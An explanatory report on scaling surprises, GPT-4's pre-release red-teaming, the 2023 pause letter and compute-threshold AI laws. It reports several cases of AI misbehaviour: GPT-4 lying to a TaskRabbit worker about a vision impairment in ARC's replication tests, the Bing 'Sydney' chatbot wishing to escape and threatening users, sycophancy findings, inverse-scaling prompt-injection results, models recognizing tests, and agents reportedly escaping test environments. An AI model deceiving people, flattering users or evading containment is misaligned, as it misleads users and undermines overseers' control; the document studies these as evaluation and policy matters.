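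Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematics word problems in both languages, all the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

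Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the exam questions with two continuous scores, and the turning point remained. One was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that knows nothing can score 0.75 on a four-option question by giving each option a probability of one quarter. The models' Brier scores improved before the turning point but fell below 0.75 only after it. Du and colleagues explained the early improvement by noting that a model that starts out confidently wrong can reach 0.75 just by learning to spread its probability evenly across the options.

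This seems a good answer to the claim that all the jumps come from scoring, at least for exam questions, but it is less helpful for forecasting. Du and colleagues found the value of 2.2 after their models had passed it, and it applies only to their own training text and way of splitting text into tokens. They also warn that there may be no further turning points at larger scales.

Chance may also affect whether an ability appears. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained identically except for the random seed. On addition problems, their results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, even under a continuous score. If large models behave the same way, two training runs of equal size could differ in whether an ability appears. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes under several continuous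 measures, including the length and variety of the words a model produces.

The way tests were scored probably explains many of the early jumps, especially in arithmetic, but it doesn't explain all of them. Even a jump that comes entirely from scoring can surprise a developer who was using that score.

### Side effects that grow with scale

Larger models can also develop unwanted behaviors. Ganguli and colleagues found that the toxicity of their models' text, meaning how rude or disrespectful it was, increased smoothly with model size, even as the loss improved.

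Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, at first followed a similar pattern. In 2022 Perez and colleagues tested models with automatically generated questions and, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) applied three of their tests to PaLM. The questions were about opinions, such as political views, and each included the user's own view. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 percent when the model grew from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10 percent at 540 billion. The researchers saw no obvious reason for the increase.

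Later studies show that sycophancy doesn't simply increase with scale. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that larger models gave in less when a user kept disagreeing over several turns, and that models trained to reason step by step resisted better still. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested tended to defer to a claim in its prompt after pretraining alone. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was mostly absent at that stage, but appeared in every model that had gone through later training. A developer who measured sycophancy only before this later training would therefore miss much of it.

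*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which models get worse as they grow. Entrants submitted 99 sets of test questions, and the organizers ran them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Some of these models were private, so entrants could not tailor their questions to them. Eleven entries won third prizes of $5,000 each, but no entry met the standard for a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize.

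Most of the winning tasks were easy for people. In one, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, and larger models more often corrected the mistake. In another, the prompt redefined a symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and the model had to answer a question that depended on the new value. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more heavily on what they learned in pretraining, and so give less weight to a prompt that contradicts it. In other tasks, the model could mistake the question for an easier one, copy bad reasoning from its training text, or draw the wrong lesson from the examples in the prompt.

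The mirage argument does not account for these results, because the winning tasks used continuous scores based on the probability of the right answer. The results are still fairly weak evidence that scale itself is harmful, because the organizers had invited people to search for failures and several of the trends reversed with PaLM, a larger model. McKenzie and colleagues call this pattern U-shaped scaling.

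In the prompt injection task, models had to ignore instructions hidden in the text they were processing. Performance at first improved with model size and then got worse. The decline matters for safety because attackers can hide such instructions in a web page or an email. A developer who tested only the smaller models would have expected the largest to be the safest.

### Forecasting abilities from small runs

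If developers could forecast abilities from small training runs, a record-size run would produce fewer unexpected abilities. OpenAI had some success with this for GPT-4 in 2023. Most methods first predict the large model's loss, then use that loss to predict its score on a test. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead predicts scores directly from training compute.

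*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) surveys several other approaches. In one, researchers let a small model try the same problem a very large number of times so they can measure even a tiny chance of success, which addresses the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues identified in small tests. Another uses a model's loss on one body of text to predict its loss on another, and works for models trained with up to about 20 times more compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would give a little over two years of warning, which is plenty. But the method predicts only loss, so somebody still has to work out what a model with that loss can do.

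Forecasts of actual abilities are less dependable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports that the simple trends linking accuracy to compute in controlled experiments often break down in realistic settings because of emergent abilities, noisy scores and differences in training methods. Training after pretraining also makes forecasting harder because two models with similar pretraining compute can end up with very different abilities.

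*Prescriptive Scaling* estimates the score that the best models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. This seems sensible for safety planning, because a developer deciding on precautions needs to know how capable a model might become with good post-training, and the average score could give false reassurance.

Developers can currently forecast loss well, and can often forecast broad test scores if their training methods stay the same. Forecasts of a particular ability are unreliable, especially when smaller models still score no better than chance.

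### What kind of surprise to prepare for

The right precaution depends on what the developer failed to foresee. Sometimes people know about an ability but misjudge when models will gain it, as with Word in Context. A developer can reduce this risk by testing partly trained models throughout a run, as Du and colleagues did, and by using scores that give credit for partial success. It can also allow for forecasting errors by putting safeguards in place before a model reaches the dangerous level.

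In other cases the model already has the ability and nobody has looked for it, as with the predictions about criminal defendants. Giving varied outside testers enough time with the model before release might have helped, as might releasing it first to a small group of users and watching what they did with it. More compute for forecasting would not have helped. Testing is harder if the model can recognize a test and behave differently during it.

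Pachocki expects models with lower loss to have abilities that nobody has imagined. These are the hardest to prepare for, because a developer cannot write tests for them in advance. The developer can still protect the model's weights, limit what the model can do inside the company, and keep the power to withdraw access, since none of these measures requires knowing what the abilities will be.

Evidence of surprising abilities is a good reason to examine a record-size model more thoroughly before using it, but a weaker reason to assume that the model is dangerous, because most of the recorded surprises involved tasks such as arithmetic and exam questions. The evidence also does not point to a particular compute threshold. The turning points in the table from Wei and colleagues range from about 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the highest is a quarter of the threshold that the EU later chose.

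## GPT-4 and the arguments for and against extra caution (2023)

OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. The company spent the months in between testing the model and training it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Outsiders could see that GPT-4 was much more capable than earlier models, but they could not tell how much more compute OpenAI had used to train it.

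### What OpenAI could forecast

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss accurately. It trained a series of smaller models by the same method, none of them using more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Shortly after the main run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data.

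The company also tried to forecast an ability, using a set of short programming problems called HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Within a group, performance roughly followed a power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are fitted constants. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate and most of the others were nearly as accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

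This was real progress, but the method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once, given enough attempts.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize. In this task, a model must judge from the odds whether someone was right to take a bet, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won by luck. Larger models had been doing worse on the task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

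GPT-4's exam results were also uneven. On a simulated bar exam it scored around the 90th percentile, compared with around the 10th for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On the Advanced Placement exam in English literature the two models got the same low grade, and on one high-school mathematics contest GPT-4 scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5. The technical report gives no advance forecasts for these exams. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) later explained part of why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, so a forecaster has to predict both.

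### What the testers found

Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, to red-team GPT-4, which means looking for flaws as an attacker would. Many used early versions with few safeguards. This was an advantage because most researchers who had tried to get dangerous information from ChatGPT could use only the public version with its safety training, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) noted.

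OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks, describes what the experts found. Those who studied weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and in some cases GPT-4 saved them several hours of research without loss of accuracy. It could re-engineer some known harmful compounds, but the testers could not get it to design new ones, and its longer answers often contained mistakes. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to make a weapon, since an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment.

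The cybersecurity experts were less impressed. GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at writing code to exploit them. It was better at drafting deceptive emails when a tester supplied background on the target.

Another tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and a tool for checking whether a chemical was for sale. Starting from a harmless leukemia drug, the system found alternatives that were for sale, and OpenAI warned that the same steps could be used to find substitutes for dangerous compounds. The tester ordered one of the alternatives. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. The tools added risk without changing the model's training compute, so a rule based on compute would not have accounted for it.

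The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, tested whether GPT-4 could spread and acquire resources without human help. ARC linked the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and pass tasks to copies of itself. ARC then studied whether this system, running on a rented server and given a little money, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust.

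In one task, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at the overall goal, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of it. This evidence was limited because ARC could not train the model further for the task and never had access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve some problems better. When ARC later tested the released version, it completed three more tasks than the early version had.

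With OpenAI's safety training, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content, though users could still get around its refusals with carefully written prompts.

OpenAI also considered delaying GPT-4 longer. It asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect competition between AI developers. They predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the pressure to move faster. OpenAI released the model anyway, describing the decision as a balance between reducing risk, allowing useful applications and learning from use.

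### An early GPT-4 in public

When OpenAI released GPT-4, members of the public had already been using an early version of it for five weeks without knowing it. Microsoft (2023) launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. GeekWire reported that Microsoft confirmed on the day of GPT-4's release that Bing had been running the early version.

The chatbot soon became notorious. In a long conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it said that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him, according to Fortune (2023). It also threatened some users.

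Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the preview's first week, that it was testing the chatbot with selected people in more than 169 countries to get real-world feedback. It said the trouble tended to arise in conversations of 15 or more questions, and that users could provoke the chatbot into responses outside its intended tone. Microsoft then limited conversations to six turns. By March 16, two days after GPT-4's official release, almost anyone who wanted to use the chatbot could.

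Microsoft may have had earlier warning. The Decoder reports that it apparently tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia in November 2022. Fortune reports that users in India seem to have encountered similar behaviour months before Roose did. Semafor quotes Microsoft as saying it had tested chat features based on earlier models in India since late 2020.

Microsoft says that it set up a joint safety board with OpenAI in 2021 to review models before release if they crossed agreed capability thresholds, and that the board reviewed GPT-4. But a later New Yorker investigation, as summarized by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in those tests and then confirmed it. Both accounts could be true if the board reviewed the model for some releases but not for the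 tests in India.

The Bing episode caused embarrassment more than serious harm, and Microsoft could restrict the chatbot quickly because it ran on the company's own computers. The episode shows that months of testing protect the public only if every company with access to the model waits for the results. It is weak evidence that scale itself was the problem, because Microsoft blamed long conversations and OpenAI's released version of the same model behaved much better.

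### The call for a six-month pause

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to human survival, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signers asked for a public and verifiable pause that included every important developer, and said governments should impose one if the companies could not agree quickly.

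The letter warned of AI-generated propaganda, job losses, and systems that might eventually outsmart people and escape their control. It argued that developers were racing to build models they could not understand or predict. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. The letter also quoted OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need independent review before training and limits on the growth of compute, and it said that point had arrived.

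The open letter collected 31,810 signatures. According to The Decoder, the signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models. Three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI company, also signed.

The letter cites a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected the harm that existing systems were doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed more caution but said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause.

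Altman had a point, since the letter did not define "more powerful". Other laboratories could not identify a limit based on training compute, because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's figure secret, and nobody could be sure that a model exceeded a limit based on ability until after training it. Later laws avoided this problem by setting thresholds in FLOP.

No leading developer publicly paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, so a pause of a few months might have disrupted its work fairly little. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from September 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed it. Tying the ban to conditions instead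 of a fixed number of months seems an improvement, because a six-month pause would achieve little if nobody used the time to solve the problem.

### Testing for extreme risks

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) set out a more detailed plan for how developers could look for dangerous abilities at each stage of a model's life. Its authors included Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. They defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption.

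"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) proposed two kinds of test. The first checks whether a model has any of nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition and the ability to spread copies of itself. The second checks the model's alignment, meaning whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown. The paper's rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that a malicious user directed it or that the model itself pursued harmful goals.

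The plan begins before training, when a developer tests earlier and smaller models, tries to forecast what the planned run will produce, and looks for unwanted behaviour that grows with scale. During the run, it repeats the dangerous-capability tests at regular intervals. If the results are bad enough, it should delay or pause the run. It can then study the cause, change the training method, or train a smaller model instead. Shevlane and colleagues advised companies not to promise customers a release date, and to have other useful work ready for the idle computers. Such preparation makes it much easier for a company to stop.

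Before release, outside researchers and auditors would examine the model, and an industry standard or a regulator could set a minimum length for this review. The developer would then widen access gradually as evidence of safety accumulated. The paper also recommends testing before some internal deployments, because a model that helps engineers write code could insert hidden flaws.

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in their plan. Testers may not think of every way a model could cause disaster, and they may miss abilities that appear only at larger scale or that nobody finds for months, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting in GPT-3. A model that can recognize a test might behave well only during the test. If developers train models to pass the tests, the results stop being informative, a problem Shevlane and colleagues compared to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions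 tests. A good result may also give a company too much confidence.

The paper doesn't use training compute as a trigger, but scale is part of how it describes frontier models, which are highly capable models that differ from others in scale, design, or the resulting mix of abilities and behaviour. It considers these models riskier partly because researchers understand them less well. A model from an unprecedented training run would usually qualify, but so would a smaller model of a new design.

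### The case for caution and the replies

The argument for extra precautions at a new scale has four premises:

1. Tests of earlier models do not cover the new range.
2. Some harms cannot be undone.
3. Waiting produces information.
4. A small chance of a very large harm can outweigh the cost of a delay.

If all four hold, a developer that trains a record-size model should test it for longer than usual before releasing it, even without specific evidence of danger.

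**Earlier tests do not cover the new range.** Shevlane and colleagues hold a moderate form of this view, since they still want developers to learn what they can from smaller models. Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) likewise argues that surprises can happen despite everyone's best forecasts.

The best reply to the case for extra caution comes from Heim and Koessler's work on compute thresholds, which argues that a model's size is a poor sign of danger. GPT-4 fits this argument fairly well, since its exam results surprised people but the experts who tested it found that it gave limited help with weapons and had little skill at cyberattack. The argument does little to counter the claim that somebody should check large models for danger, which Heim and Koessler themselves accept.

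**Some harms cannot be undone.** OpenAI relied on this premise when it withheld GPT-2, and the signers of the pause letter applied it to the loss of human control. The argument is less persuasive for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since the developer can restrict access, as Microsoft did with Bing. But the developer can't retrieve stolen weights or weapon instructions that a user has already copied.

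The usual objection to extra caution is that if a less careful developer releases a similar model a few months later, the first developer's restraint may only postpone the harm. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed a six-month pause because he thought it would simply benefit China. The replications of GPT-2 show that the objection is serious when a model is cheap to copy.

However, a release can also make rivals move faster. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 found that the model would probably affect international stability mainly by increasing demand for competing products in other countries, and the study's forecasters expected a delay to reduce acceleration. Shevlane and colleagues point out that sharing test results could have the same effect, because a company that learns it is behind may cut back on safety to catch up. How rivals would respond to a delay is an empirical question,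 and the answer will vary by case. A delay is worth more if the developer has a long lead or its competitors agree to wait too.

GPT-4's months of testing support the premise that waiting produces information, because the experts found problems that OpenAI then reduced. The pause letter's signers made a broader version of this claim. They expected six months to be enough for the whole industry to develop safety rules.

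OpenAI and Microsoft have both argued that developers can learn some things only when people use their systems. Microsoft (2023) called real-world testing of the Bing preview critical to its success. The company had apparently not anticipated what people would do in very long conversations, and more months of the same internal tests might not have revealed this. This is a strong argument for a small early release but a weak one for a large release, because a developer can usually learn about unexpected uses from a few thousand people. The argument also doesn't apply to harms too severe to learn about through experience.

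Another worry is that if companies keep buying chips during a pause, the first training run afterwards may be much larger than any before it, and people will have less time to adjust to each new level of ability. Supporters of this view call the stockpile of chips a compute overhang. Altman made this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the February 2023 essay that the pause letter quoted in support of its own case.

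The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. If training compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, a six-month pause would let developers train with twice as much compute as before, which lowers loss by only about 3 percent on the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted. A three-year pause would allow a 64-fold jump and lower loss by about 19 percent, before counting any improvements in method. The overhang is therefore a much stronger objection to a long pause than to the one the letter requested. Regulators could also reduce the overhang by raising the compute limit in small steps, and companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training.

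**A small risk can outweigh a delay.** Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36 percent of AI researchers thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This suggests that many people in the field take the possibility seriously, though it doesn't measure how likely such a catastrophe is or how much any one model would add to the risk.

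Delaying better models also harms people, though less visibly, because patients, students and businesses go without the models' help in the meantime. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, called the proposed moratorium a terrible idea and pointed to new uses of AI in education, health care and food. Choosing between these views requires weighing the benefits lost to delay against the risk.

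### A break-even calculation

Let B be the value of the benefits lost through a delay, H the cost of the harm, and Δp the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of that harm. The delay pays for itself if

Δp × H > B

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a month's delay costs $1 billion in lost benefits and that the harm would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the harm by more than 0.1 percentage points ($1 billion ÷ $1 trillion). The table gives the break-even reduction for other assumptions, and assumes that a six-month delay costs $6 billion.

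| Cost of the harm | One-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 percentage point | 6 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| $10 trillion | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The value of a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk, which can be much less than the risk itself. Suppose a month's delay costs $1 billion and the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is 0.5 percent. The expected loss is $5 billion, but if a month of testing has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the disaster, the delay reduces that loss by $500 million, half of what it costs. The delay would be worthwhile only if the tests had more than a one-in-five chance of preventing the disaster. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how well the developer can use the extra month to test the model.

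The calculation's largest gap is that nobody knows Δp. Forecasters can hardly tell a reduction of 0.05 percentage points from one of 0.2 for a kind of disaster that has never happened, yet the calculation gives a different answer for each. It also assumes that every extra month of testing reduces the risk by the same amount. Testers usually find the obvious problems first, so the sixth month will probably reduce the risk less than the first.

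The result also depends on what rivals do. If there is an even chance that another company would cause the same harm during the delay, the reduction is worth only half as much, and the break-even figure in the example doubles to 0.2 percentage points. A compute overhang would raise it further. But if one company's delay leads others to slow down, the benefit is larger than calculated.

The calculation also treats all losses as money and adds them together, regardless of who bears them. The developer loses sales and perhaps its lead during a delay, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who had no say in the release. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to wait less than the public would want. The calculation suits human extinction especially badly, because no price for it is credible and nobody could make up the loss later.

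Finally, the calculation covers only delay, which is one of the more expensive precautions. Belfield suggests that before a large training run, a company could tell its government the run's expected dates and compute, the model's expected level of ability, and who will test the model and for how long. The company would already have most of this information, and preparing it would cost a small fraction of what the run costs. A precaution that cost $1 million would only have to lower the probability of a trillion-dollar harm by one in a million to justify its cost.

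## Governments write compute thresholds into law (2023–2026)

Belfield's idea that a company should brief its government before a large training run resembles a rule the United States had already tried. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the federal government about very large training runs, including planned ones. The European Union and three American states have since passed laws that also use training compute to decide which developers have special safety duties.

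### The American executive order

The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counted both integer and floating-point operations, so developers could not avoid it by switching to integer arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genomes of viruses, the threshold was 10^23 operations, about a third of what GPT-3 took. A specialized model trained with that much compute might help someone design a pathogen even if it could do little else.

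A company above either line had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, the results of red-team tests, and what it had done in response to those results. Heim and Koessler point out that the order did not require companies to run such tests or secure the weights. They thought the reporting duty would still push companies to do both, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. These provisions gave the government no power to delay a release.

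As of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, although researchers estimated that one biological model had crossed the lower threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that two publicly available models had passed 10^26 by April 2025. President Donald Trump had already revoked the order that January, on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) recounts. The order ended at about the time the first released models crossed its main threshold, so there is little evidence about how well it would have worked. Companies may have filed non-public reports about planned training runs.

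In its last days, the Biden administration had also used the 10^26 figure in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule too.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. The AI Act classifies such a model as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

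In the EU, a model that crosses the compute threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider can present evidence that it does not. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account its parameters, training data and number of users.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. These duties took effect in August 2025.

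The Act's preamble counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model) toward a model's training compute. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining. They argued that scaling laws describe only pretraining, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model, so its compute would have to be measured repeatedly. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Neither way of counting captures such an improvement if it requires only 1 percent more compute.

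The Commission's July 2025 guidelines ask providers to estimate a model's total training compute before starting a large pretraining run, so a company may have to notify the Commission before the model exists. As a rough test, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes a provider itself if its changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold would be 10^25 FLOP.

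For the first year, the Commission could not punish providers that ignored these duties. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

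### Unreleased models and the research exemption

The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking the two companies how they contained and tested their models.

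Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. On this reading, a company could train a record-size model, give it tools and run it for months in its own laboratory, and the law would apply only once customers got access.

Parts of the Act's text weigh against that reading. The same article excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The duty to notify the Commission in advance would also make little sense if the Act did not apply to models until their release. But the drafters probably had planned trials in mind, and it is unclear whether an accidental break-in from a test environment counts as real-world testing.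 The exemption should protect a company less if it was testing a model it had already released.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission can require a company to prepare for a model's release but has little authority over what happens to the model before then, including what precautions the company takes before deploying it internally.

### California's vetoed bill and the law that replaced it

In 2024, California's legislature tried a much stricter approach with Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least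 $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous.

A state working group then studied the question. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the group's report emphasized transparency, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the findings to redraft another bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

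SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the ban on dangerous releases. Newsom had said he objected to using size as the trigger, yet the law still uses it and mainly changes what a developer must do after crossing the threshold. In the law's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged his objection by warning that smaller companies' models may also become dangerous and that the state may then need more legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025, as copied in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

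The compute count under SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and most of the duties apply to it.

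A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, what protections it will then apply, and how it secures the weights of unreleased models. It must also describe how the company reviews the risks before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

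When the company releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and outside testers' role in them. The report is not due until release, so the public may have no time to read it beforehand. The company must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

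### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law largely follows California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

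The Illinois House of Representatives passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the act's main duties closely resemble those of the other two states, and most of them begin in January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that California and New York have no comparable requirement. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must describe any important departures from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish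 a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The table shows when the main duties under each law apply. The order and SB 1047 appear for comparison, though neither is in force.

| Law | Compute line | Before or during training | By release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Report plans and security measures | Report results of red-team tests | Continue reporting |
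| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Report serious incidents |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 and $100 million | Safety protocol, security, shutdown ability | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Annual audit; report incidents in 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Published framework | Transparency report | Report incidents in 15 days |
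| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Published framework | Transparency report | Report incidents in 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Disclosure statement (2027), published framework (2028) | Transparency report | Report incidents in 72 hours; annual audit (2028) |

### Few of these laws can stop a release

None of the laws in force requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Californian, New York and European rules as generally requiring developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. A company in California that found its new model dangerous could publish that finding and release the model the same day if its own framework allowed it.

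California's SB 53 obliges a company to comply with its own framework, so a written promise not to release a model above a certain level of danger becomes a legal duty. The company can still weaken the promise without anyone's permission, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law mainly makes it harder to abandon a commitment quietly. This probably matters more than it sounds, because a company that changes its framework shortly before a major release will have to explain itself to journalists, employees and investors.

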